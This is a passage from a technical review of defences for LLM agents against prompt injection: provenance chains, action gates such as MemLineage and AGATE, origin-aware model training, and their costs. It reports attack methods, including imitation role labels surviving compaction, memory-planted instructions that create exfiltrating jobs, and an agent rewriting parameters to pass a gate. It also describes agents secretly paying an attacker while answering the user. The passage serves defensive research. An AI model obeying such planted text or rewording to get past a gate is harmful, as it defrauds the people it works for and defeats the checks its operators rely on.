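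These figures come from the designer of the winning system, who also built the version of MemLineage it was compared with. The figures assume that every channel is labeled correctly at the start. Still, the result for trusted tools doesn't depend much on implementation, because a system that records only the last tool can't trace what that tool read.

### How coding agents lose track of who spoke

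In some programs, ordinary code discards the data's origin before the model starts writing. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found this in popular open-source coding agents. These programs store each message with a field that shows whether it came from the user, the model or a tool, until they condense a long session through compaction.

Five of the nine programs tested then join all the messages into one text and write the speaker's role as ordinary words in front of each. They don't mark similar words inside a file or web page as content, so the summarising model can't tell a genuine role label from an imitation and records the planted text as the user's instruction. The other four programs keep each role in a separate field that the content can't change.

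| How the program passes roles to the summariser | Programs | Summaries that turned planted text into a user instruction |
|---|---|---|
| As words in the text | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| As words in the text | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| As words in the text | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| As separate fields | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

Each program ran with the same three models, so the difference didn't come from the models. In a larger test of pi, the rate was lower, at 67–69%, but nearly the same for models from three companies. When Dabirsiaghi removed the imitation label and kept the other words, pi's rate fell from 87% to 6% on models from two companies. Developers can therefore fix most of the problem by escaping role labels in outside content before joining the messages, or by keeping the roles in separate fields throughout.

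This result isn't directly comparable with the 96–100% that Xu and colleagues found without any imitation of role labels, because the two experiments counted different things. Xu and colleagues included notes that looked like an established procedure, while Dabirsiaghi counted only text that the summary attributed to the user. The models also differed, and the prompts in the earlier experiment encouraged useful notes but didn't address sources. Separate role fields prevent one kind of false attribution, but they don't link every claim in a summary to its proper source.

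The four safer programs often kept the planted text in their summaries and described it as something the agent had read in a document. A false account number could survive in the same way. A role field would show that the number came from a tool, but not which page it came from, so the note would still need parent hashes.

Condensing the summary again doesn't remove planted text that is already in it. In all 54 sequences tested, the text was either present through all five rounds or absent from all of them. The original tool output is gone after the first round, so the program has to preserve the source before then.

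Dabirsiaghi also tested a repair for summaries that a model has already written. The program still has the user's real messages, so it can compare them with every statement that the summary attributes to the user. If a statement resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the program demotes it by keeping the statement but removing the attribution. At the recommended setting, this caught 77% of the false attributions and demoted 2% of the legitimate content. A stricter setting caught 82% but demoted 9%. Requiring an exact match with the user's words demoted 72–100% of the legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase.

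An instruction warning the summariser about injected text did much worse, stopping only 13–25% of the cases. But the code check hasn't been tested against an attacker who imitates the user's phrasing, and the 2% figure comes from only four clean sessions. Dabirsiaghi works for the software vendor Pixee. The main counts rely on a language model's judgments, although a second model agreed on all 18 summaries in a sample. Small judging errors wouldn't change the conclusion, because the difference between 0 and at least 13 out of 15 is so large.

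### When a trusted tool repeats a false claim

Some agents store probabilities instead of notes. For example, A could believe with 95% probability that the vendor uses its old account and with 5% that it uses a new one. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studied such a memory. Each new report changes the probabilities according to its reliability $r$. If there are only two possible values, a report of the false number changes that number's odds to

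$$
\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{r}{1-r}.
$$

An early version estimated $r$ from the wording. Confidently phrased false claims got an average $r$ of 0.96, which multiplies the odds by 24. An attacker can easily write confidently, so Singh capped $r$ at the source's trust level. Each report from a web page with a trust level of 0.2 then multiplies the odds by 0.25, making the false number less likely. In simulations, 50 false reports from such a source couldn't overturn four trusted ones.

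The attacker then sent the same claim through a trusted tool that had read the attacker's data. The memory gave the claim the tool's high level, and attack success returned to 100%. When the claim kept the level of its original source, success fell to 0% again. However, Singh supplied the correct source in the simulation and didn't build software to find it, so the 0% is what label tracking would achieve if it never missed an ancestor.

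The limit also blocks true information from untrusted sources. When a reliable correction arrived through a source with a level of 0.3, average accuracy on conflicting reports fell from 100% to 54%, and to 21% where there were many false reports. This happens because the formula counts any report with $r$ below 0.5 as evidence against the value it contains. If the vendor really changes banks and announces this only on its website, the memory assigns the old account a higher probability each time it reads the announcement. A company that uses such a memory should send the conflict to a person instead of resolving it by probability.

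### Missed ancestors or too many

B may pay an attacker if the system misses an ancestor. But if the system labels everything as untrusted, people have to review even legitimate payments, and they may stop reading the requests carefully.

Ouyang and Hou measured how often legitimate work was blocked, using 13 tasks that mixed trusted data with untrusted text. A system that judged the context as a whole allowed none of them. One that checked the source of each value, such as the payee or the amount, completed nine and still blocked every value from the attacker. Xu and colleagues found a smaller loss when the software deleted 20% of the source labels and treated the gaps as unknown. No attack succeeded, but the share of confirmed, legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%.

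Better measurements of influence could reduce this drawback. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that selects the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from only those messages. The new response can't copy from the omitted messages, but they may still have affected the selection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests removing an input and observing whether the agent's action changes. For example, A could write its payment summary once with the invoice page and once without it. This requires extra model runs, and it could miss the influence of two pages that contain the same false number, because removing only one of them would change nothing.

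*GIF* (2026) instead calculates how sensitive the output is to small changes in each part of the input. In one example, a private address had no effect on the output, and the method correctly scored it zero, while a method based on attention gave it 9%. The guarantee holds only near the input the model received, so the score doesn't directly show what would have happened with a completely different invoice.

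A rewrite can also preserve the data's meaning without keeping any of its words. NeuroTaint, which Cai and Wen (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for changes of wording, effects on the agent's decisions and content that persists in memory. On 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks, it was considerably better than an existing label-tracking system at finding links between sources and actions. Louck points out that it analyses the agent's actions after they happen, which helps an investigator but is too late to stop B's payment.

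None of these methods is reliable enough to establish that a bank account number is free of untrusted influence. For payments, the company should give A's output the lowest trust level of anything in its context, and treat data with unknown ancestry as untrusted. It can use weights for less serious decisions, such as which old notes to show first.

The company can avoid much of this inconvenience if ordinary code copies the account number from the vendor file into a separate record. A would write the explanation and propose which vendor to pay. Because a web page could still influence that proposal, B should also check the vendor's name against the purchase order.

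## How should an agent act on a verified chain?

B's check of R0 to R3 shows that the account number came from a public web page, which gives the request trust level 0. The company could write that level into B's context and let the language model decide whether to act on the request. It could also use an action gate, which is code outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call.

### A label that only the model reads

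Suppose B's software puts the line "source: public web page, untrusted" above the account number. This label is only more text in the model's input. It may influence what the model does, but if the model calls the payment tool anyway, the software still makes the payment.

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (May 2026) includes a small test of such advice, based on the agent system OpenClaw. An attacker emails a tip about a "daily health check" that contains a web address the attacker controls, and the agent saves a summary in memory. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that sends its results to the attacker.

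In the test, the model received OpenClaw's standard warning about external content, and markers around the saved note identified it as external. The model still created the job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 attempts, and in 7 of 10 in a two-stage version. The paper doesn't name the model and treats these numbers as illustrative until a larger study is done. The owner had asked for this job, so the model had a good reason to go ahead. The invoice case has the same difficulty, because the company wants to pay and only one detail is false.

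A gate doesn't depend on the model's judgment. When B's model calls the payment tool, the gate receives the call first, looks up where the account number came from, and can refuse the call. Text on a web page may lead the model to try again, but it can't change the gate's code.

This only works if every payment goes through the gate. If B can run shell commands and has the bank's access key, it can contact the bank directly, so the company should keep the key in the payment tool, where B can't read it. *Sleeper Channels* also requires a sandbox around the agent, because the gate can't stop actions that bypass it.

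### What the invoice page may authorise

The company doesn't have to ban the invoice page from the whole process. A wrong sentence in A's summary moves no money, so the page may supply text for it. It may not authorise the account number. The gate needs a rule for each part of the payment:

| Part of the payment | Sources that may authorise it | Permitted use of the invoice page |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | The vendor file, or an employee who confirms the number | A may mention the page's number in the summary |
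| Vendor | The purchase order | A may use the page to find the right order |
| Amount | The purchase order | B may compare the two amounts |
| Explanation for the accounts | Any source | A may summarise the page |

In the original attack, the account number's chain ends at R0, so the gate refuses the payment. If ordinary code had copied the number from the vendor file into its own record, the gate could allow the payment even though the model had also read the web page.

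### MemLineage's five verdicts

Ouyang and Hou built a gate of this kind into MemLineage, whose lineage rule gives each memory entry a trust label based on its ancestors. The gate finds the memory entries that the call's parameters refer to and takes their least trusted label. It then applies a rule for each sensitive parameter. For example, a trusted bill or a new request from the user may supply the recipient of a transfer. A to-do item in outside text may be in the context, but it can't authorise the recipient.

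The gate then gives one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | What the gate does | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Runs the call | The number came from the vendor file |
| Deny | Refuses the call and tells the agent that untrusted content is involved | B doesn't pay |
| Ask the user | Holds the call until the user decides | An employee phones the vendor |
| Remove and retry | Deletes the untrusted text from the prompt and has the model try again | The model looks for the number elsewhere |
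| Repair and retry | Replaces only the unauthorised value with one from an authorised source | B pays the account in the vendor file |

The company's settings determine which of the last four verdicts the gate uses when it finds a problem. If no authorised value exists, a gate set to repair denies the call.

Repair is convenient but can go wrong when the outside information is true. Suppose the vendor has changed banks and the vendor file is out of date. The gate would replace the correct new number with the old one and pay a closed account. MemLineage records both the rejected source and the one it used, which helps afterwards. When an account number changes, I expect most companies would prefer to have an employee decide.

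The gate reads the labels from markers that MemLineage's software places around each memory entry in the prompt. This is better than asking the model which entries it used, but it relies on the software to neutralise any imitation markers in outside text, which several of the coding agents in the previous section did not do. Keeping the labels in a separate table would avoid the problem.

### Six attacks on a banking agent

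Ouyang and Hou tested the gate with gpt-5.3-codex on six task-attack pairs from AgentDojo, combining three banking tasks with two attacks. One task was to pay a bill from December 2023. The attacks placed the attacker's goal in the agent's data as a to-do item.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures only | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
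| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Remove and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The difference between one successful attack and none means little here. If the true success rate were one in six, six attempts would all fail about a third of the time:

$$
(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33.
$$

The task counts are uncertain too. Ouyang and Hou's results section credits denial with four completed tasks, but their discussion section says two.

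Because the model resisted most attacks by itself, the tests also included a deliberately vulnerable agent. This agent was instructed to trust workflow records in tool results, and the attack looked like such a record.

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Signatures only | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
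| Remove and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Repair and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4, plus 4 repaired |

The gate clearly made the difference here, because the model no longer resisted the attack on its own. In two of the undefended runs, the agent correctly answered the user's question about spending but also sent money to the attacker, so the user might not have noticed the payment. Removing untrusted text was safe but inefficient, because the model kept attempting the same payment.

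Six attempts are still very few. The 95% interval around a success rate of zero extends to 39%, and all six pairs come from one set of banking tasks. Repair also relied on information that a real company wouldn't have automatically. AgentDojo doesn't label its data by source, so Ouyang and Hou took the trusted bill values from the benchmark's correct answers. A company would need to get them from a reliable vendor file or its invoicing system, and the results don't show how often those sources would contain the right value.

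### Counting everything the model has read

The gate in *Sleeper Channels* is stricter. It counts every piece of content that has entered the model's context since the session began, together with the text of the tool call that the model wrote. A model therefore can't remove an attacker's influence by paraphrasing it. For an action $\alpha$, the rule is

$$
\text{allow}(\alpha) \iff \text{kind}(\alpha) \in \mathcal{C} \ \wedge\ \text{known}(\alpha) \ \wedge\ \big(\Pi_\alpha \subseteq \mathcal{T} \ \vee\ \text{approved}(\alpha)\big).
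$$

$\mathcal{C}$ is a fixed list of consequential actions, such as sending messages, writing files and creating scheduled jobs. The second condition requires a known source for every input. $\Pi_\alpha$ is the set of all sources behind the action, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of sources the owner trusts. The gate allows a listed action only if all its sources are trusted or the owner has approved the action. It denies unlisted actions that would change anything.

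In the health check example, the saved note keeps the email sender's label, so the gate blocks the scheduled job. The owner can still approve it. An approval contains a hash of the exact action, including the destination address, and can be used only once, before it expires. It arrives through a separate device that the model can't write to. If the model changes the address after the owner approves the job, the hash no longer matches.

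OpenClaw already asks its owner to approve some shell commands, but whether it asks depends on the command, not on where the data came from. An owner who sees "create daily health check" has no reason to suspect an address in the middle of the command. The stricter gate would show the full action, although people may still miss one wrong address in a long preview.

*Sleeper Channels* includes a proof that the gate never allows an action outside its rule. The proof assumes, among other things, that every read and write passes through one of ten checkpoints and that the source labels are correct when data arrives. The accompanying code connects five of the ten checkpoints to a simulated version of OpenClaw's scheduler and passes 42 tests. Nobody has yet measured the gate in a working agent. The planned study includes at least 200 runs for each combination of attack and defence, as well as 50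 harmless tasks.

Those harmless tasks matter because this rule could constantly interrupt an agent. Once B has read one web page, every later payment in that session needs approval, even if the account number came from the vendor file. MemLineage's rule for individual parameters avoids many of these interruptions, but it can miss a page's influence on which vendor the model chose. For B, the company could use the rule for individual parameters when the vendor and amount match a purchase order, and ask for approval otherwise.

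The paper also proposes limits, based on Meta's Agents Rule of Two, for skills, which are small add-on programs that an agent can write or install. A skill may process untrusted content, change stored data or communicate with the outside world, but it needs explicit approval to do all three. Under this rule, the company wouldn't let one skill read invoice pages, update payment records and instruct the bank without explicit approval.

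### AGATE

A chain shows where a value came from, but the gate must also check who permitted the action. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) combines the two checks in a gate inside the agent's harness, the program that assembles the model's context and runs its tool calls.

AGATE accepts permission only from the operator's settings and from approvals that the harness itself reports. A sentence in a document, such as "the finance director has approved all refunds", can't create a permission. An approval covers one exact set of parameters and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses. The operator can also grant broader permissions with limits on each amount and on the total. A separate list of recent actions triggers another review when the agent repeats one, for example by writing to the same file again.

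AGATE traces the data's origin by comparing text instead of following a signed chain. When the agent reads a page, AGATE stores hashes of 12-character pieces of the text. When the agent later makes a tool call, AGATE looks for the same pieces in the parameters. If it had registered the invoice page, it could recognise the false account number in B's payment even if A's memory had lost the page's record. But AGATE stores at most 512 pieces from each source, which cover at most 6,144 characters, so it could miss a number near the end of a long page.

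Matching fails when the text changes. In one test, an agent had to clean up a mailbox and could delete messages permanently only with standing authorisation. A file in its memory falsely claimed that the user had given this authorisation. AGATE refused the agent's first call because the parameters contained text from an untrusted source. The agent rewrote the parameters, and its next call reached the deletion tool, which was a harmless imitation that deleted no real mail. A provenance chain would still link the rewritten text to its source if the software had recorded the rewritten text's parents.

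Matching also blocks legitimate work. In 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE refused at least one call. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight refusals to ordinary reuse of a file's content and two to files that only shared a name. The eighth correctly followed the configured rule. They didn't measure how many tasks failed as a result. In a separate fix, they limited the check to fields that transmit data, which removed four false refusals caused by descriptions of a command.

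AGATE's evaluation includes 153 attack-chain records. They document attempts from several experiments, many of them run without AGATE, and include cases in which the model refused, so 153 isn't the number of attacks that AGATE blocked.

Some of the runs without AGATE show why a gate is useful. Agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when it was apparent from the text, and in 23 of 52 when the wording was routine and the harmful step was hidden in the files. These two sets of scenarios also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

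For twelve scenarios with business tools such as refunds and messaging, Zhang and colleagues counted refusals under three settings:

| Tools permitted in advance | Refusals for missing permission | Refusals because of data or file paths |
|---|---|---|
| 22 tools | 5 | 23 |
| Only those the scenario needs | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

One task was to process two refunds if a standing authorisation existed. A file planted in memory contained a claim that it did. With no tools permitted in advance, AGATE blocked the refund call because that claim wasn't a real approval. When all 22 tools were permitted, the agent could use the refund tool without one, leaving only the data check. The company should therefore not give B general permission to pay and rely on data checks for everything else.

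The results for the three settings come from different rounds of testing, and one attack can cause several refusals, so the refusal totals don't show which setting is safest. The experiments also don't compare AGATE with and without its data check on the same system. On OpenCode, one of the test platforms, AGATE recorded problems but couldn't stop the calls. Before relying on the gate, a company has to check that its harness lets the gate refuse a call.

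### Permissions that only narrow

AGATE checks permission for each call. Rajagopalan and Rao (February 2026) instead attach permissions to the signed instructions that agents pass to each other, which they call authenticated prompts. Each prompt contains its text, its permissions, and the text and signatures of its immediate parent and of the user's original request. It leaves out the prompts in between, so it stays about the same size however long the chain gets.

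The permissions consist of allowed resources $A$, denied resources $D$ and further constraints. When an agent derives a new prompt from an earlier one, the software combines the earlier permissions with the rules for the tool and the organisation:

$$
A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{parent}} \cap A_{\text{tool}} \cap A_{\text{org}}, \qquad
D_{\text{new}} = D_{\text{parent}} \cup D_{\text{tool}} \cup D_{\text{org}}.
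$$

The new prompt allows only what all three allow and denies whatever any of them denies, so permissions can shrink along the chain but not grow. Suppose the company's original request denies changes to the vendor file. If hidden text on the invoice page persuades A to request such a change, A's new prompt inherits the denial and the tool rejects the request.

This requires checking the whole chain. In Rajagopalan and Rao's procedure for a tool call, the verifier checks the caller's signature and takes the inherited permissions from the caller's request. If A has its own signing key and leaves out the denial, the verifier wouldn't detect the omission. B should also verify the earlier prompts, as in one of the paper's attack examples, and recompute the permissions from them.

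The denied resources are specified by patterns, such as any name that contains "credential". Agents can easily get around these patterns by accident. In one of AGATE's scenarios, an agent copies a secret value from a file called `checksum.txt`, whose name wouldn't match that pattern, into a public internet record.

Narrowing also doesn't help if the original permission is too broad. If the company lets B pay up to $2,000 to any account, a payment of $1,200 to the attacker is within that permission at every step. The company has to state in the original request that the account number must come from the vendor file.

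### Does the hash chain detect every attack?

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks, with no false alarms, across six categories that they call exhaustive. Besides authenticated prompts, the system uses authenticated context, a signed history of everything the agent has done. After each tool call, the software computes

$$
H_{n+1} = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(H_n\,|\,\sigma\,|\,\text{result}\big),
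$$

where $H_n$ is the previous value and $\sigma$ is the signature on the request for the call.

Like any hash chain, a provenance chain exposes unauthorised edits, such as an intruder inserting "the user is an administrator" into the agent's stored history.

Now suppose G fetches the invoice page with the false account number. The company authorised the fetch, so $\sigma$ is valid. The result is the page exactly as the vendor's site sent it, and the software includes it in the next hash:

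$$
H_1 = \mathrm{SHA256}\big(H_0\,|\,\sigma_G\,|\,\text{page with the false number}\big).
$$

Anyone who checks the history later gets the same value. The hash chain proves that the agent received this page, but it can't detect that the page was false. It would also preserve any hidden instructions on the page, and the system would then rely on its permissions to block the actions they call for.

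The six categories are injected instructions, disguised instructions, gradual changes of meaning, unauthorised changes to the context, harmful combinations of tools, and replayed requests. They don't include false data from an authorised source, so the 100% doesn't cover the invoice attack. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that the system doesn't verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions, and B's payment would be such a misuse.

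The figure is also hard to assess for the attacks it does cover, because the paper gives one representative attack per category and postpones the full evaluation details until acceptance. To detect gradual changes of meaning, the defence uses a language model or another trained model to score how well the agent's current request matches the user's original one. That score can be useful, but cryptography doesn't guarantee that it is right.

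Authenticated context also lets a tool require a signed statement that an earlier step has succeeded, which would help B more than the hash chain would. If the payment tool required a statement that finance had confirmed this account number, B couldn't pay until finance had done so.

### CaMeL, FIDES and later systems

Much of this work builds on two systems from 2025. CaMeL attaches permissions, called capabilities, to individual data values. FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tracks labels for trust and secrecy through an agent's tool calls and blocks calls that break its rules, regardless of how the model assesses the text.

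According to Ouyang and Hou, FIDES discards its labels when a task ends. It could stop B from using the false account number during the task in which A reads the page, but if A saves the number in its memory and B uses it next month, the label is gone. MemLineage therefore stores the label with the memory entry, and Ouyang and Hou suggest using the two systems together.

Other systems differ mainly in where they get their rules. Progent, also from 2025, lets developers write rules for each tool and its parameters, and MemLineage's gate uses the same format. AuthGraph, from May 2026, is meant to derive the rules from the user's request. According to Zhang and colleagues, the system first works out which tools and data sources the task needs, before any outside content can interfere, and then compares this plan with what the agent is doing. If the plan takes the account number from the vendor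 file but the agent takes it from a web page, the two don't match. The company would have less to configure, but a wrong plan would produce a wrong rule. APPA, from July 2026, also continues the information-flow approach.

### Models trained to see where text came from

Other research tries to make the model itself treat data according to its label. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, September 2026) changes how a language model processes its input. The application assigns each token one of four numbers: 0 for the developer's instructions, 1 for the model's own earlier output, 2 for the user and other trusted content, and 3 for untrusted outside content.

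A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The modified model adds a second list that represents the token's origin:

$$
\mathbf{x}_i = \mathbf{E}_{\text{token}}[t_i] + \alpha\,\mathbf{E}_{\text{origin}}[r_i],
$$

where $t_i$ is the token, $r_i$ is its origin number, and training sets the strength $\alpha$. An attacker can write the words "trusted source" on a web page, but those words would still have origin 3.

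The origin also affects attention, the process by which a model decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$
\text{score}_{ij} = c_{ij} + \beta(r_i, r_j).
$$

The first term is the ordinary score, which depends on the content. The second is an adjustment that depends only on the two origins. At the start of the second training stage, it is strongly negative when the model's own output or the user's text would draw on untrusted text. An adjustment of $-\delta$ multiplies the untrusted token's weight by $e^{-\delta}$ before the model rescales all the weights. For $\delta = 5$, this leaves about 0.7% of the original weight. The untrusted token therefore still has a small influence, and further training can change the adjustment.

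The training has two stages. The first uses 105,000 ordinary examples, including conversations, mathematics and code, to get the model used to the new signals. The second uses 60,200 examples, about 40% of which contain an injected instruction that the model must ignore. The paper reports attack success rates close to zero on four datasets, compared with 17–33% for an unprotected version of LLaMA-3-8B, and describes the result as robust against attackers who know the model's internals.

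However, the training examples make the problem easier than it is in practice. Each injected instruction is labelled untrusted, while the document around it is labelled trusted. A real application would have no way to identify which sentence an attacker had added, so it would have to label the whole invoice page as untrusted. A then has to summarise a page that its model has learned to suppress. If the model suppresses too much, the summary is useless, but if it keeps the page's facts, the summary includes the false account number.

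Even a very low attack rate in such tests is a statistical result about the attacks that researchers tried. The company could use such a model for A to reduce bad requests to B, but it would still need a gate at the payment tool, because the model can make mistakes and the gate can check the account number against the vendor file every time.

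## What do these chains cost to run, and which formats exist?

B would run its checks on every payment request, and each check takes storage, somebody's attention and a little computing time. The computing will take less of the company's effort than looking after keys, protecting the programs that sign, and dealing with personal data in records that nobody is supposed to delete.

### Milliseconds of computing

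Liu and Yu timed their three linking designs on an Apple M1 Pro laptop, running 1,000 trials of each at a depth of five. Checking the links took an average of 24.3 microseconds for the signed linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph, which has more signatures to verify. The paper's abstract describes these times as per hop, but its evaluation section describes them as at depth five, which could mean the whole chain. Even if they are per hop, B would need about 1.5 milliseconds to check the three links between R0 and R3 with the co-signed graph, the slowest design.

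These figures leave out the signature on each record. When Liu and Yu included it, verifying a linked list of three records took 0.832 milliseconds, and signing took 0.171 milliseconds per record.

In the cloud test of the co-signed graph, which used servers in three separate groups of data centres, issuing the records took 3.651 milliseconds on average and complete verification took 5.015. The test left out TLS encryption and a key-management service (a separate service that holds private keys and signs on request). A real payments system would probably use both.

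They also timed whole tasks on a single machine, including the tool call and the language model's answer. The averages over 30 tasks per design were:

| Design | Whole task | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes |
| Signed linked list | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
| Co-signed graph | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

The linked list ran slower than the co-signed graph even though it does less work, so chance variation must be about as large as the overhead. The timings for individual steps are more useful. In the co-signed runs, issuing the child's record took 11.6 milliseconds and verification took 16.7, compared with 681.3 for the language model.

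Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), the protocol for claims about what a sender did, has similar verification times. Ghosh's two verifiers had median times of 0.80 and 1.22 milliseconds. The sender waits much longer because its evidence needs a signed tree head that covers the latest records, and the signer issues at most one tree head per second. An agent that has just received an approval must therefore wait about a second before it can prove the approval.

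Ouyang and Hou timed the parts of MemLineage on a single processor core:

| Operation | Median time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Sign an entry | 27.5 |
| Verify a signature | 80.8 |
| Add an entry to the log | 3.7 |
| Make an inclusion proof in a log of 16 entries | 16.4 |
| Make an inclusion proof in a log of 256 entries | 298.7 |
| Check an inclusion proof from a log of 64 entries | 3.2 |
| Work out a trust label from eight parents | 1.0 |
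| Run the action gate | 0.7 |
| Write an entry, all steps together | 213.6 |
| Verify and label eight retrieved entries | 717.8 |

Proof time grew 18-fold when the log grew 16-fold, from 16 to 256 entries, so the program probably recomputes most of the Merkle tree for each proof. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the tree's extra levels, but those only double the length of the proof, from four hashes to eight. If proof time keeps growing in proportion to the log, a proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. A program that stores the tree's intermediate hashes would only have to look up 20 of them.

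The table also leaves out MemLineage's slowest option, the language-model judge, which adds a model call to every write. Ouyang and Hou put a typical call to a large model at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Even a 100-millisecond call would take over 400 times as long as the rest of the write.

### Bytes per link

An Ed25519 signature has 64 bytes and a SHA-256 hash has 32. A chain of $n$ links therefore grows by at least

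$$
n \times (64 + 32) = 96n \text{ bytes},
$$

or 960 bytes for ten links. Real records are larger because they also contain a content hash, names, times and a nonce. Formats that write signatures and hashes as hexadecimal text double the size of both.

The median size of Ghosh's messages ranges from 1.9 kilobytes for a message with only a permission to 11.7 kilobytes for one with three claims. A message with a single claim takes 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, 7 to 13 times as much as the same request without evidence. The largest messages would take up roughly 3,000 tokens of a model's context. But only the verifying code needs the evidence, so B's software should remove it before passing the request to the model.

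Merged inputs add more overhead than long chains. If A summarises 50 web pages, its record needs 1,600 bytes for the parent hashes alone, and B also has to receive the 50 root records. Checking their signatures would take about 4 milliseconds at MemLineage's speed.

### Keys and the programs that use them

Before B can verify anything, somebody has to decide which keys go into the registry. For the company's own programs, an administrator can do this during installation. For a vendor's agent, an employee has to confirm that the key belongs to the vendor. Email is a poor way to confirm this because the attacker may be reading or writing the vendor's email.

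The registry's software can also go wrong. After mistakes during early development, Ouyang and Hou made their registry reject a second registration under an existing identifier and added a separate command for changing keys. If a new registration could silently replace an old one, a partly trusted program could attach an attacker's key to someone else's identity.

Companies replace keys from time to time so that an unnoticed theft does limited damage. Suppose A gets a new key in April. Its notes from March were signed with the old key. If the registry keeps only the new key, those notes no longer verify and MemLineage would drop them. A can't sign them again, because the new signatures would change the records' hashes and break every later pointer. The registry therefore has to keep old public keys and the dates when each was valid.

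A stolen key causes more work. In PCM, the receiver removes the key, which invalidates everything it ever signed. Honest senders must then resend their messages, and the receiver must treat whatever it accepted since the theft as unverified. For B, that could mean reviewing weeks of completed payments. Ghosh leaves a key-replacement schedule to a later version, and Liu and Yu haven't built a production procedure for replacing keys either.

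Ghosh recommends running the signing program apart from the agents, for example under another user account or in a separately administered system. The company then has one more service to update, monitor and keep online. If the signer stops, A can't make records and B has to hold the payments.

If a company runs several copies of B, they also have to share one list of accepted nonces. PCM's current software keeps a separate list in each process, so the company has to route all of one sender's messages to the same copy.

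### What a hash gives away

A provenance record is useful because B can see who did what, but so can everyone else who receives the chain. In PCM, every record a receiver gets includes the sender's identity, the name of the person who approved the request, the time, and the tool name. Rampalli (2026) warns in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* that records about an agent's memory can also reveal which sources the agent has read.

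*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) advises keeping personal data, message texts and passwords out of such records, because companies store the records for years and show them to outside auditors. A record that has to refer to content should contain the content's hash instead.

As with the hidden entries in Hasan and colleagues' chains, a plain hash doesn't protect short or predictable content. A laptop can hash every payment amount below $10,000 within seconds, since there are only about a million of them in whole cents. The same attack works on the content hash of a whole payment request if the attacker knows its layout and has to guess only the amount.

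PCM therefore mixes in a random number, called a salt, and computes

$$
c = \mathrm{HMAC}(s, v),
$$

where $v$ is the hidden value and $s$ is a random 32-byte salt. The record contains only $c$. B receives $s$ and $v$ separately and can check that they produce $c$, while somebody who sees only the record would have to guess the salt too. For the same reason, PCM's signer gives salts only to the agent whose session they belong to.

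Selective disclosure means revealing some values and keeping others hidden, and it needs a separate salt for each value. If the amount and the account number shared a salt, A would have to reveal that salt along with the amount, and anyone could then use it to find the account number by testing guesses. PCM has one commitment for all the arguments of a tool call, so an agent has to reveal all of them or none. An agent can't take back a value it has revealed, and its signed message proves to others that the value is genuine.

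Rampalli also advises receivers not to keep an agent's provenance data after making their decision. This protects privacy but makes it harder to trace a wrong payment six months later. The company could keep the signed records, which contain salted commitments, and store the invoice pages and salts separately, with restricted access and a deletion date.

### What a tombstone leaves behind

Someone will eventually ask the company to delete data. A vendor who is a sole trader may want their old bank details removed, and EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases. An append-only log is designed to prevent such deletions or make them visible.

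MemLineage handles deletion with a tombstone, which is a new log entry that names the old entry and gives the reason for deleting it. Ouyang and Hou keep the old log entry in place so that an attacker can't quietly delete inconvenient evidence. The log itself contains only a hash of each note's identifier and signature, while the text is in the agent's memory. The company can therefore delete the text as a separate step:

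| Item | After the tombstone alone | If the company also deletes the note |
|---|---|---|
| The note's text in A's memory | Still there | Gone |
| The note's hash in the log | Still there | Still there |
| Proof that the log contains the note | Works | Works if somebody kept the identifier and signature |
| Check of A's signature on the note | Works | Impossible, because the signature covers the text |
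| Backups, copies at other companies, and summaries made from the note | Still there | Still there |

Even the signature can reveal deleted text, because anyone who keeps it with the note's other fields can try likely texts until one verifies. MemLineage prevents this by putting a random nonce in each entry, as long as the company deletes the nonce along with the text. The tombstone can also leak data. A stated reason such as "Anna Müller asked us to delete her account number" puts her name in a log that nobody can edit.

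The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with. A may have condensed the note into three others, and B may have sent the chain to an auditor. The company can use the parent hashes to find everything in its records derived from the deleted note and delete those texts too, but it cannot delete copies held by others. As a precaution, it can encrypt each note with its own key, which MemLineage's format allows, and destroy the key when it deletes the note. This also makes encrypted copies and backups unreadable, but not copies that somebody has already decrypted.

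The invoice chain is easier to clean up because its records contain only hashes of the data. The company can delete the invoice page and keep R0, but then nobody can check the account number against the page. Whether a leftover salted hash still counts as personal data is a legal question.

### C2PA, SCITT and its profiles

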